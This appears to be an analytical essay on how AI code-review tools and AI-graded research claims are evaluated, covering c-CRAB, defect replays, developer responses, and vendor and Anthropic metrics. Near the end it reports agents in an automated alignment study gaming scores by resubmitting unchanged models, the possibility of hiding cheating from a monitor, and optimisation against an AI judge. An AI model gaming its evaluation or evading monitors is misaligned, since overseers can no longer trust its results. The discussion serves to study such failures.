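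Human labelling errors affect an audit the same way a judge's errors affect its score. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 10% of valid comments and 10% of invalid ones. A true rise from 50% to 60% then appears as a rise to only 58%, and the team needs about 605 labels per version instead of 385 to detect it. These errors make the audit more expensive but don't create a false gain.

Reviewer errors that differ between versions are more dangerous. If version B explains its false claims more persuasively, reviewers may accept more of them, and hiding the version's name won't prevent this. The team can reduce the risk by requiring reviewers to record the line of code or test result that settles each claim. A second reviewer can then check that evidence without relying on how convincing the comment sounds.

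## Checks based on code behaviour and developers' actions

An outcome check measures a reviewer model by whether a test fails, a defect turns up months later, or a programmer changes the code. If a judge and a reviewer model misread a function in the same way, their mistake doesn't change what the function does when someone runs it. But most outcome checks rely on a model for part of the work, and none measures exactly whether the reviewer's comments are valid.

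| Check | What goes in | What counts as success | What a model may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests made from human comments | A pull request and the reviewer model's comments | The code passes a test after an agent acts on the comments | Write the tests and revise the code |
| Replay of historical defects | An old change that later needed a fix | A comment identifies the defect | Match comments to the defect |
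| Developers' responses | Comments on live pull requests | A developer accepts the comment or changes the code | Interpret the replies, or write them |
| Randomised trial | Pull requests assigned to reviewers by chance | Fewer defects after merging, or less reviewing time | Nothing, if people trace the defects |

### Turning human comments into tests

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduced c-CRAB, which grades review comments by their effect on the code. One of its cases comes from a Python library for Telegram chatbots. A pull request changed a function that checks keyboard layouts, and a human reviewer noticed that the function accessed a row's contents before checking that it was a row, so the input `[1]` would crash it. The test for this case calls the function with `[1]` and passes only if the function returns `False`. It fails on the original code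 and passes on the corrected code.

c-CRAB scores a reviewer model by first having it comment on the original pull request. A coding agent then revises the code using those comments, and the benchmark runs the test on the result. In the keyboard case, OpenAI's Codex raised the same concern in different words. A standard word-overlap metric gave its comment a score of zero, but the comment led to code that passed the test.

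Zhang and colleagues started with 1,313 human comments and kept 234.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Comments left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 671 | 1,313 |
| GPT-5.2 removes comments that don't raise a specific, checkable problem | 410 | 595 |
| Scripts and a coding agent set up each project so that its code runs | 410 | 595 |
| GPT-5.2 writes a test that fails before the fix and passes after it | 339 | 481 |
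| Claude Code, given the human comment, revises the code until it passes | 184 | 234 |

The last filter matters most for interpreting the scores. It removed 247 of the remaining 481 comments because Claude Code couldn't turn them into code that passed within a set number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues wanted any later failure to reflect the review, not the agent's limits. However, the filter also guarantees human reviewers a score of 100%. Without it, they would have scored 49% on the 481 comments.

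### What the c-CRAB scores measure

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Passed, tests that run the code (of 42) | Passed, tests that inspect the source text (of 192) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 16 | 59 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 13 | 45 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 16 | 38 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 16 | 31 | 20.1% |

Of the 234 tests, 97 (41.5%) were passed by at least one of the four tools. These scores measure recall of the problems that human reviewers raised. A false comment usually doesn't lower a tool's score, and a valid comment about a different problem doesn't raise it. Codex passed 47 tests with 324 comments, while Claude Code passed 75 with 1,336.

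Two annotators also read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and considered 77 (84%) useful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tools mostly raise different problems from those people raise. This is plausible, although six pull requests are a small sample.

Most of the tests inspect the text of the code under review, for example to see whether a certain name appears, and never run it. In one case, a human reviewer objected to a database field's 200-character limit and asked for a `TextField` instead. Claude Code pointed out the same limit but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. The test looked for `TextField`, so the revised code failed. Zhang and colleagues count this in the benchmark's favour, because a higher limit doesn't solve the underlying problem. But Claude Code's claim about the limit was true, so its comment failed the test despite meeting the standard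 of validity.

Tests that run the code depend less on one particular solution than tests that inspect its text. Three of the four tools each passed 16 of the 42 tests that run the code, so the overall ranking depends mostly on the tests that inspect the text.

### What execution adds when models write the tests

In c-CRAB, models choose the comments, write the tests and revise the code, so they can still introduce errors. Two of the researchers checked 50 tests against the original comments and reported 84% agreement. The problem cases included tests that covered only part of a comment and tests that were overfitted to one implementation.

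Unlike the other tools, Claude Code also revises the code in the benchmark, and it may follow its own comments better than theirs. The benchmark contains only cases that Claude Code was able to repair. The three-way tie on tests that run the code is some evidence against a large advantage, but 42 tests can't rule one out. Claude Code might also repair a defect that no comment mentioned. Running it without comments would show how many tests it passes unaided.

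Even so, running the tests adds evidence that a judge's opinion can't provide. A test written by GPT-5.2 enters the benchmark only if it fails on the original code and passes on the corrected code, and both versions come from the project's history. If GPT-5.2 writes a test for a defect that doesn't exist, the test usually won't meet both conditions, and c-CRAB will discard it. A test might still meet them because of an unrelated difference between the versions, but a programmer can check for this by reading the test.

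### Replaying historical defects

A defect replay runs a reviewer model on old changes that people approved and later had to repair. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has good records for this because developers can label a repair with "Fixes:" and the name of the change that caused the problem. Google contributed to Sashiko, an AI reviewer for kernel changes.

In *False positive identification rate*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN.net, Paf (2026) reports that Sashiko caught about 50% of the bugs in a replay of this kind. The evidence is second-hand, and Paf doesn't say how many changes the test included or who decided whether Sashiko had identified the right bug.

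The figure is impressive if correct, because human reviewers had missed all of those bugs. As in *CR-Bench-v2*, the defects are also real regardless of any model's judgment. But a replay includes only defects that someone has found and fixed, and a recent model may have been trained on the fixes. If an AI judge decides whether each comment matches the known defect, its errors also affect the result.

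A replay measures how many known bugs a reviewer model finds, but not how many false alarms it raises. Suppose two models each review 100 old changes, each containing one known bug, and both find 50 of the bugs. One model posts 100 comments and the other posts 2,000. Both score 50%, although programmers would have to read 1,950 other comments from the second model. The list of known bugs is incomplete, so some of those comments may identify real bugs, and people would have to check a sample to estimate the number of false alarms. They would still have to do this if the team added changes with no known bugs.

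Another LWN.net reader, iabervon, replied that false alarms can make code worse as well as waste time. This would happen if a tool found half of the bugs but its other comments led developers to introduce twice as many. Paf considered this worry overblown and had not yet seen Sashiko wrongly label something a definite bug that must be fixed, though its more tentative comments were less reliable. This is one user's experience, but it suggests that a team should measure false alarms separately for confident and tentative comments.

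### What developers say about the comments

Developers' replies provide evidence about both good and bad comments. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026, *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*) studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments and the replies to them in 239 open-source projects. The table shows the reasons for the 56.3% rejection rate mentioned earlier.

| Developer's response | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
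| Accepted | 11,297 | 36.4% |
| Started a discussion with colleagues | 2,276 | 7.3% |
| Rejected because the problem did not exist | 7,570 | 24.4% |
| Rejected as redundant or out of scope | 2,585 | 8.3% |
| Rejected because of a deliberate design choice or a preference | 7,345 | 23.6% |

In one case, CodeRabbit recommended error handling for a new function. The developer replied that the code was a prototype and intentionally had none. CodeRabbit was right that the function lacked error handling, but the study counts the comment as rejected. In another case, CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop in code that loads pages of questions, and the developer explained that the server determines when the pages run out. The 24.4% in the table covers cases like the second and is the study's closest figure to a share of invalid comments.

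That share applies only to comments with replies, which were 9% of the 332,693 that CodeRabbit posted in these projects. Developers may leave a comment unanswered because they agree and simply fix the code, or because they consider the comment worthless. By this measure, the false share of all comments could be anywhere from about 2%, if every unanswered comment were valid, to 93%, if none were.

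A model also interpreted most of the replies. The researchers classified 297 by hand and used GPT-5.1 for the rest, after finding an agreement (kappa) of 0.74 between its labels and theirs. Interpreting a developer's reply is easier than judging whether a claim about code is true, but the instructions given to GPT-5.1 may have inflated the number of rejections. The researchers instructed it to label a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed, planned to act or called in a colleague, so a reply that only asked CodeRabbit to explain its comment could count as a rejection.

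Lin and colleagues then asked GPT-5.1 to predict which comments developers would reject, without showing it the replies. It flagged only 3% to 15% of the rejected comments, depending on the prompt and on whether it saw the code change. This resembles the leniency that Pan and colleagues found, although no judge could have guessed some of the developers' preferences. A small Qwen model trained on the other replies flagged 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of its flags were right. If the test sample had the overall rejection rate, flagging every comment would have been right 56% of the time.

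### What developers do about the comments

Instead of relying on replies, a team can check whether the code changes. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, a year-long evaluation of more than 1,900 code repositories at the software company Atlassian. They counted a comment as resolved if developers changed the commented lines in the next commit (the next saved set of changes) and resolved the issue. From 10 to 15 July 2025, developers resolved 38.70% of RovoDev's comments and 44.45% of human reviewers' comments.

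The human figure is a useful comparison because developers often leave their colleagues' comments unresolved too. But the two groups of comments probably differ, since people may raise harder questions about design, which a developer can't settle by editing a line.

Resolution rates from different studies can't be compared directly. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) reports that 72.9% of review comments from GitHub's Copilot were resolved, almost twice RovoDev's rate, but part of the difference may come from what each study counts. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, points out that a closed discussion or an edited line doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem.

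Alenezi gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. One edit reformats the line without changing what it does. A second edit rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third solves the problem, and a fourth, in a separate helper function, reintroduces it. A measure based on edited lines would record a success after the first edit. A test that checks only the reviewer's example, −3, would pass after the second, third and fourth edits.

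In simulated histories of 441 problems, a rule that treated edited lines as repairs wrongly reported success in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. (The match with Copilot's figure is a coincidence.) Alenezi built these histories from small artificial programs, so the result shows that the rule can fail badly but not how often it fails in practice. He proposes attaching several tests to each comment and rerunning them whenever the code they depend on changes. In the simulation, this reduced the rate of false successes to 11%.

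RovoDev's resolution rate is also harder to interpret because Atlassian used resolution to tune the tool. Before RovoDev posts a comment, GPT-4o-mini checks whether it fits the code change, and a smaller model filters out comments that seem unlikely to lead to a repair. Atlassian trained the smaller model on over 50,000 earlier comments, labelled by whether developers had resolved them. This training can push the tool towards comments that are easy to act on, though it isn't circular in the way that training on an AI judge's verdicts is, because the labels come from developers' actions.

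### False comments accepted and valid ones ignored

The score formula for AI judges also applies to developers' responses. If developers act on a share *a* of valid comments and a share *b* of invalid ones, the resolution rate is *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*, where *p* is again the share of comments that are valid.

Suppose 70% of version A's comments are valid, and developers act on 50% of its valid comments and 10% of its invalid ones, so its resolution rate is 38%. Version B has the same validity but comments more on typos and less on design. Developers act on 65% of its valid comments and still 10% of its invalid ones, so its rate is 48.5%. The team would report a gain of more than 10 points, although the comments are no more accurate and may be less important.

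Developers sometimes also act on false comments. One Atlassian engineer described a RovoDev comment as "Good suggestion. Incorrect." and added that it had pointed to something worth explaining in the code. If the engineer had added an explanation there, a measure based on edited lines could have counted the false comment as a success. Developers may also make a harmless change because it takes less time than arguing.

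Valid comments can go unused because there is a deadline, the developer doesn't understand them, or someone has planned the repair for later. Lin and colleagues count a promise to fix the problem in another pull request as acceptance, but a measure based only on the next commit would miss it. Using both measures would catch more of these cases.

### When the developer is an AI agent

Developers' responses are useful as outside evidence only if they come from people. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests written by AI agents. An AI tool also reviewed 248,641 (8.8%) of them, and in 208,145 of these, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. The number of such same-product pull requests rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third.

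These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers counted only agents that left an identifiable signature. Agents from the same product may use different models, and people may have reviewed some of the same pull requests. The study didn't measure how the agents that wrote the code responded to the comments, so it shows how common the situation is but not how it affects resolution rates.

Suppose a reviewer model wrongly claims that a function needs an extra check, and the agent that wrote the function adds one. The lines change, the agent closes the discussion, and the dashboard shows the comment as resolved. If the agent has instructions to address every comment, *a*, *b* and the resolution rate are all close to 100%, whether or not the comments are true. If the agent decides for itself whether to act on a comment, its response is another AI judgement. It can make the same mistake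 as the reviewer, particularly when both run on the same model.

A team should report resolution rates separately for pull requests where a person responded and those where an agent did. Where an agent responded, the team needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent's agreement, such as a test that fails before the change and passes after it. c-CRAB uses tests like this, so it can have an agent apply the review comments without counting every change as a success.

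### Merge decisions and reviewing time

A change can pass a test and still be unacceptable, because maintainers, the people responsible for a project, also care whether it fits the project's design and whether others can understand it later. On c-CRAB, the tools did poorly on comments about design and documentation, and their pass rates on comments about how easy code is to maintain ranged from 7.9% to 27.0%.

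Maintainers weigh such considerations when deciding whether to merge, but their decision is better evidence about the pull request than about its review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests in projects where AI agents write code. Maintainers merged 45.20% of those that only AI tools had reviewed and 68.37% of those that only people had reviewed. The paper attributes part of the difference to noisy AI comments. Another explanation is that people spend their time on the pull requests they expect to merge, leaving the rest with only automatic comments.

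Atlassian's results on speed raise a similar problem. Pull requests with RovoDev comments took a median of 14.35 hours to complete, against 20.73 hours for those without, and had fewer human comments, 2.87 on average against 4.45. But the RovoDev comments weren't assigned at random, so the two groups of pull requests may have differed in other ways. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues therefore also compared the 52 weeks before the tool's wide release with the 24 weeks after it, and found that both measures fell. That comparison is stronger because it doesn't depend on which pull requests received comments, but other events at Atlassian around the same time could have contributed.

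Fewer human comments may mean reviewers have less work or that they look less carefully. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), automated review replaced part of human review, and the remaining human review became thinner. The share of pull requests merged stayed about the same, but that share can't show whether more defects got through.

Evidence from other companies is mixed. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025), nine developers used a review tool for 15 days, and four said it saved them time. The paper also cites an earlier industry study in which AI-assisted review improved bug detection, but pull requests took longer to close because some suggestions were redundant or wrong.

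### A randomised trial of two reviewer models

The team in the running example most wants to know how the two versions of its AI reviewer compare in practice, and a randomised trial would measure this. The team would randomly assign each new pull request to version A or version B, so that any other differences between the two groups would be due to chance. A third group without an AI reviewer would show whether either version is worth using.

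The main outcome would be escaped defects, which are defects that reach the merged code and surface later, for example within six months. People who don't know which version reviewed a change would trace each defect back to the pull request that introduced it. The count should include defects that developers introduced while following a false comment, which addresses iabervon's worry. It should also cover every pull request in each group, even those on which the tool posted nothing, because leaving those out would repeat the problem with Atlassian's first comparison.

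The team should also record how long people spend reviewing, including time spent reading and answering false comments. The time from opening a pull request to merging it is easier to collect, but much of it is nights, weekends and waiting.

Escaped defects are uncommon, so the trial has to be large. If 5% of version A's pull requests lead to an escaped defect, the formula for planning a human audit gives about 900 pull requests per group to detect a fall to 2.5%, and about 6,700 to detect a fall to 4%. Assigning whole teams to one version requires more, because pull requests from the same team tend to be similar. Assigning individual pull requests requires fewer, but developers may learn from version B's comments and then write better code in the pull requests that version A reviews, which would make the difference look smaller.

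Many teams can't reach numbers like these, but a large company can. Atlassian's comparison of pull requests with and without RovoDev comments covered 86,614 of them in about seven months.

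## Published improvement claims that rest on AI grading

Most public benchmarks of AI review tools come from companies that sell one. Qodo, which sells one, acknowledges this in *AI Code Review Benchmarks* and adds that the vendor's own product often wins. Qodo reports in *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* that its tool beat seven rivals. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Building a better Bugbot* that developers now resolve over 70% of the bugs flagged by Bugbot, the review tool of the software company Cursor, up from 52%. Martian, which is independent of the tools it ranks, publishes an open benchmark, Code Review Bench.

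Some claims about research also depend on AI grading. Anthropic, Claude's developer, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents found ways to make other models behave better. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard claimed in a 2026 paper that AI models outperform people at peer review.

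The table covers the same questions for each claim. "Not disclosed" means that the information is missing from the publisher's own page, and "not reported" means that it is missing from other people's accounts. Neither label proves that nobody checked.

| Claim | Who produced the outputs | Who wrote the answer key | Who graded | What people checked | What the figure supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
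| Qodo's tool comes first, with an F1 score of 60.1% | Qodo's tool and seven rivals | An AI model inserted defects into real code | An AI judge; model not disclosed | The coding rules and the defects; any check of the judge not disclosed | Qodo's tool best matched this list of defects, according to this judge |
| Bugbot's resolution rate rises from 52% to over 70% | Successive versions of Bugbot | No key; the final code is the evidence | An AI model; which one not disclosed | The model's verdicts on internal examples; number not disclosed | Developers fixed a larger share of the flagged bugs |
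| Martian's offline rankings | Commercial review tools | 173 reference comments; authors not reported | AI judges | No formal comparison of the judges with human labels | How well the tools matched known problems in 50 pull requests |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from under 1% | Claude and Anthropic's staff | No key; a scale from Epoch AI | Anthropic's own models | Not reported | Anthropic's models rate far more of the work as led by Claude |
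| AI agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour | Open models trained with the agents' methods | Existing benchmarks | Fixed rules or AI judges, depending on the test | About 25 examples and 25 responses per benchmark | The models improved on tests the agents had not seen |
| AI peer reviews beat human ones | AI models and people | No key; a rubric | AI models and people | Which reviews were better, without seeing the papers | Both kinds of grader preferred the AI reviews |

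Qodo and Cursor both sell a product that they rank against competitors. Martian does not.

### Qodo's benchmark of inserted defects

Qodo started with 100 pull requests that open-source projects had merged. It used a language model to make the code break each project's rules, then added one to three functional bugs to each pull request. A final check found more problems that were already in the code, which brought the answer key to 580 issues. The AI judge counted a comment as a hit if it described a listed issue accurately and pointed to the right lines.

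The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A tool would score about 60% if both were 60%, or if precision were 80% and recall 48%.

Inserted defects make a better answer key than a model's opinion of existing code, because a programmer can compare the code before and after the change. But the mix of issues affects which tool wins. Each pull request had at most three functional bugs, so at least 280 of the 580 issues (48%) must be broken coding rules or problems from the final check. Qodo, which advertises its product for enforcing an organisation's own standards, gave every tool access to the rules in an AGENTS.md file and ran the rivals with their default settings. A tool that ignores that file by default would be at a disadvantage.

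Qodo doesn't disclose which model inserted the defects or which one its own product uses. If they were the same, the product might be unusually good at spotting the kinds of defects that model tends to produce. The answer key may also omit some real defects, which would make the tools' precision look too low.

The judge may well be accurate, since it only has to match comments to known defects, but there is no published error rate. Qodo tells buyers to ask whether a benchmark's publisher checked the judge, and accepts any of three answers: a clear rubric, repeated scoring or a comparison with human labels. Its own benchmark has a rubric, but none of the eight reasons Qodo gives for trusting the benchmark is a comparison with human labels.

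According to *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* (Jai, 2026), Qodo had not published the list of inserted issues by February 2026, so outsiders could not repeat the scoring. Jai writes for DeepSource, which also sells a review tool, and discloses this interest.

### Different results on the same projects

Jai found that every vendor with a published benchmark came first in its own. The code review company Greptile reported that its tool caught 82% of the known bugs in 50 pull requests from five projects. Another vendor, Augment Code, later ran a test on the same projects, and Greptile's tool scored 45%.

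With 50 bugs, the 95% interval around 82% runs from about 69% to 90%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the tests differed. Greptile looked for one bug per pull request, while Augment added issues missing from Greptile's answer key. Augment also reported precision and F-scores, so the two percentages may not measure the same thing. Each company sells one of the tools it ranked.

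DeepSource tested tools on 165 publicly catalogued security flaws and hid the tools' names from its AI judge. The company ran the test itself, but it published the individual verdicts, not just a single score, so an outsider could relabel a random sample and estimate the judge's error rates.

Martian's offline test draws on the same collection of 50 pull requests as Greptile's and Augment's. According to Qodo, whose own product competes with the tools Martian ranks, Martian acknowledges that its reference comments are incomplete and that nobody has formally calibrated its judges against human labels. Martian's independence removes an obvious motive for choosing a favourable design, but its judges could still be more accurate on some tools' comments than on others.

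Martian also records whether developers act on review comments in public projects. CodeRabbit advertises that it ranked first in that analysis, which it says covers nearly 300,000 pull requests. Martian warns against comparing tools directly on these data, because each tool works on a different mix of projects. Nobody can calculate true recall from the data either, because the number of bugs the tools missed is unknown.

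### Cursor's resolution rate

When a pull request merges, an AI model decides whether its author fixed each bug that Bugbot had flagged. Kaplan reports that Cursor, while developing this measure, checked every internal example with the pull request's author and found that the model had classified nearly all of them correctly. He doesn't give the number of examples or the error rate, but the check is direct evidence about the grader's accuracy, and neither Qodo nor Martian has reported anything comparable.

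A small, constant error rate would not explain the gain. If the model misclassified 5% of fixed bugs and 5% of unfixed ones, a rise from 52% to 70% in the share of bugs it judged fixed would correspond to a true rise from about 52% to 72%. The gain could be false only if the error rates had changed a good deal between versions. They may have changed somewhat, because Cursor's check covered its own engineers' pull requests, and Bugbot now reviews more than two million a month, including those of outside customers.

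Bugbot also flagged more bugs per review, 0.7 instead of 0.4. Developers fixed about 0.5 per review, up from about 0.2, and still left about 0.2 unfixed. The resolution rate therefore didn't rise simply because Bugbot flagged bugs more cautiously.

The weaker step is treating "fixed" as "valid", because developers sometimes act on false comments and leave valid ones unaddressed. Zhao overlooks this in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* when he describes the 48% of bugs left unresolved at launch as false positives. Cursor also used the resolution rate to guide its changes over 40 major experiments, which could have favoured bugs that are quick to fix. Scores on BugBench, Cursor's separate test set of bugs labelled by people, could help settle the question, but Kaplan gives none.

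Zhao later reported a resolution rate of 78.13% for Bugbot, compared with 63.49% for Greptile, 48.96% for CodeRabbit and 46.69% for GitHub's Copilot. An AI judge again decided which comments developers had addressed, this time in public projects only. Zhao mentions no human check of its verdicts on rivals' comments. The tools also comment on different things. According to Kaplan, Bugbot at launch filtered out compiler warnings and documentation errors before posting, so it may post fewer of the minor comments that developers ignore.

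Cursor's figure for Copilot is also 26 points below the one in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*. Because one product's rate can vary this much between studies, Bugbot's 15-point lead over Greptile is weak evidence that Bugbot's comments are more accurate.

Bugbot can now write fixes as well as comments, and Cursor reports that over 35% of these fixes end up in the pull request. A ready-made fix makes any comment easier to resolve, so recent resolution rates may partly reflect convenience. This matters less for the earlier rise to 70%, because the feature had only just entered testing when Kaplan reported that rise.

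### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's index rates how much of each R&D task is automated, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale's levels. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no human in the loop. In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4 and over 90% was at AL3 or above. No measured area had reached full autonomy.

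Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude did. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Neither article mentions an error rate or a human audit of the ratings, and without such a check the measurement is circular.

The 26% figure is sensitive to errors in distinguishing AL3 from AL4, which depends on how closely a person directed the work. Suppose 90% of the work belongs at one of these two levels. If the models wrongly rate a tenth of the AL3 work as AL4 and make no other errors, the true share at AL4 is 19%. If they wrongly rate a fifth of it as AL4, the true share is 10%. If they instead rate some AL4 work as AL3, the true share is higher than 26%.

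The rise since February is harder to attribute to rating errors. If no real rise had occurred, the rating models would have rated almost no AL3 work too high in February and about 29% of it too high in August. A change of rating model or prompt could conceivably cause that, and neither article specifies whether the same model rated both months. Anthropic could test this by having the August model rate February's tasks again, and by asking staff who haven't seen the ratings to classify a random sample from each month.

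People at Anthropic read some of the agents' work for security reasons. The company's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to human reviewers. Because these cases are selected for being the most worrying, they can't show how much of the ordinary work Claude led.

In a related outside review in November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing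 R&D.

This makes a large increase in Claude's role more plausible, but it doesn't validate the 26%. AI could speed up research a great deal while working under close direction, or lead many tasks that have little effect on the overall pace. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder for others to check. The company plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics, and they could audit the ratings.

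### Hidden tests for automated researchers

Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents spent up to 48 hours on each problem designing training methods, and a separate program scored the trained models on three to five benchmarks.

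For each problem, the researchers also kept one test that the agents were never told about, and the operating system blocked the agents' access to its data. On all ten problems, the method that led on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Nobody had used the hidden scores to choose these methods, so the agents had not merely fitted the visible tests.

Some hidden tests were more demanding than others. The test for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in the material it processes, moved to a new setting where the model uses software tools, while the test for power seeking used different games from the same collection. People had inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. This would reveal a badly flawed test, but if 10% of the labels in an answer key were wrong, a sample of 25 examples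 would still have about a 7% chance of containing no errors.

A further test used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations to provoke misbehaviour and a judge scores the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every problem. Since Claude models both designed the training and graded the results, a shared mistake about what counts as safe behaviour could inflate the scores. But the connection between the judge and the models it graded is weaker than in self-grading, because the replies came from models such as Qwen and Llama, and the researchers prohibited training on Claude's outputs. They mention no comparison with human labels in their description of the audits.

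The models may have become worse at following instructions. Scores on IFEval, which uses fixed rules in a program to check whether a model followed instructions, fell on all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. With only 200 prompts, none of the drops was large enough to fail the researchers' capability check, but all ten are unlikely to have fallen by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't establish that the models' abilities are unchanged.

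The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. This is weaker evidence because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues point out both limitations and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to raise the Petri score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After trying over 50 solutions, it reached a score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scores 72%. Nobody had used Petri to select methods in the main experiments. Here Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the Petri score directly, so the 65% may partly reflect a better fit to the judge, as version B's score may in the running example.

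The reported rate of cheating also depends on AI graders. A monitor scanned 1,601 attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones, and together they identified 39 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. The 2.4% includes only cheating the monitor detected, and the researchers caution that a more determined agent might try harder to hide it.

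Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that when tasks are hard to supervise, automated safety research could contain systematic errors that people and AI agents both miss, leaving everyone falsely confident. Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had benchmarks, and accept that their results may not extend to research without benchmarks.

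### Human and AI graders of peer reviews

King and Worthington compared human and AI reviews of academic papers, using both human and AI graders to decide which were better. Musgrave, a political scientist who criticised the study in his newsletter, reports that both kinds of grader favoured the AI reviews. The AI reviews won on practically every measure, though not always decisively. Musgrave doesn't give separate figures for the two kinds of grader, so they could have agreed on the winner but differed widely on particular measures.

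According to Musgrave, the human graders didn't have the papers under review, so their agreement is not the strong outside evidence it would normally be. If a review claims that a study left out an important control group, a grader without the study can tell whether the criticism is clear and plausible but not whether it is true. People who label code-review comments without seeing the code have the same problem.

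Musgrave also objects that the study had no placebo test to separate style from substance, although King and Worthington mention that AI models tend to prefer AI-written text. One such test would be to rewrite the human reviews in the style of the AI ones without changing their criticisms. If their scores rose, style would explain part of the AI reviews' lead. Another would be to insert false criticisms into some reviews and check whether graders who had the papers gave those reviews lower scores.

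His third objection is that graders scored the reviews against a fixed set of criteria, which rewards a review that covers everything. A good human reviewer may instead concentrate on the one or two problems that should decide whether a journal publishes the paper. Musgrave doesn't dispute that AI reviews are far cheaper, or that they can catch errors a tired person would miss in the final pages. His account includes no reply from King and Worthington.

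Musgrave read the paper and thought it overclaimed before he gave it to Claude Opus 5.5, whose review confirmed and extended his view. But the objections don't depend on Claude's judgment, because a reader can check in the paper's methods whether the graders had the manuscripts.
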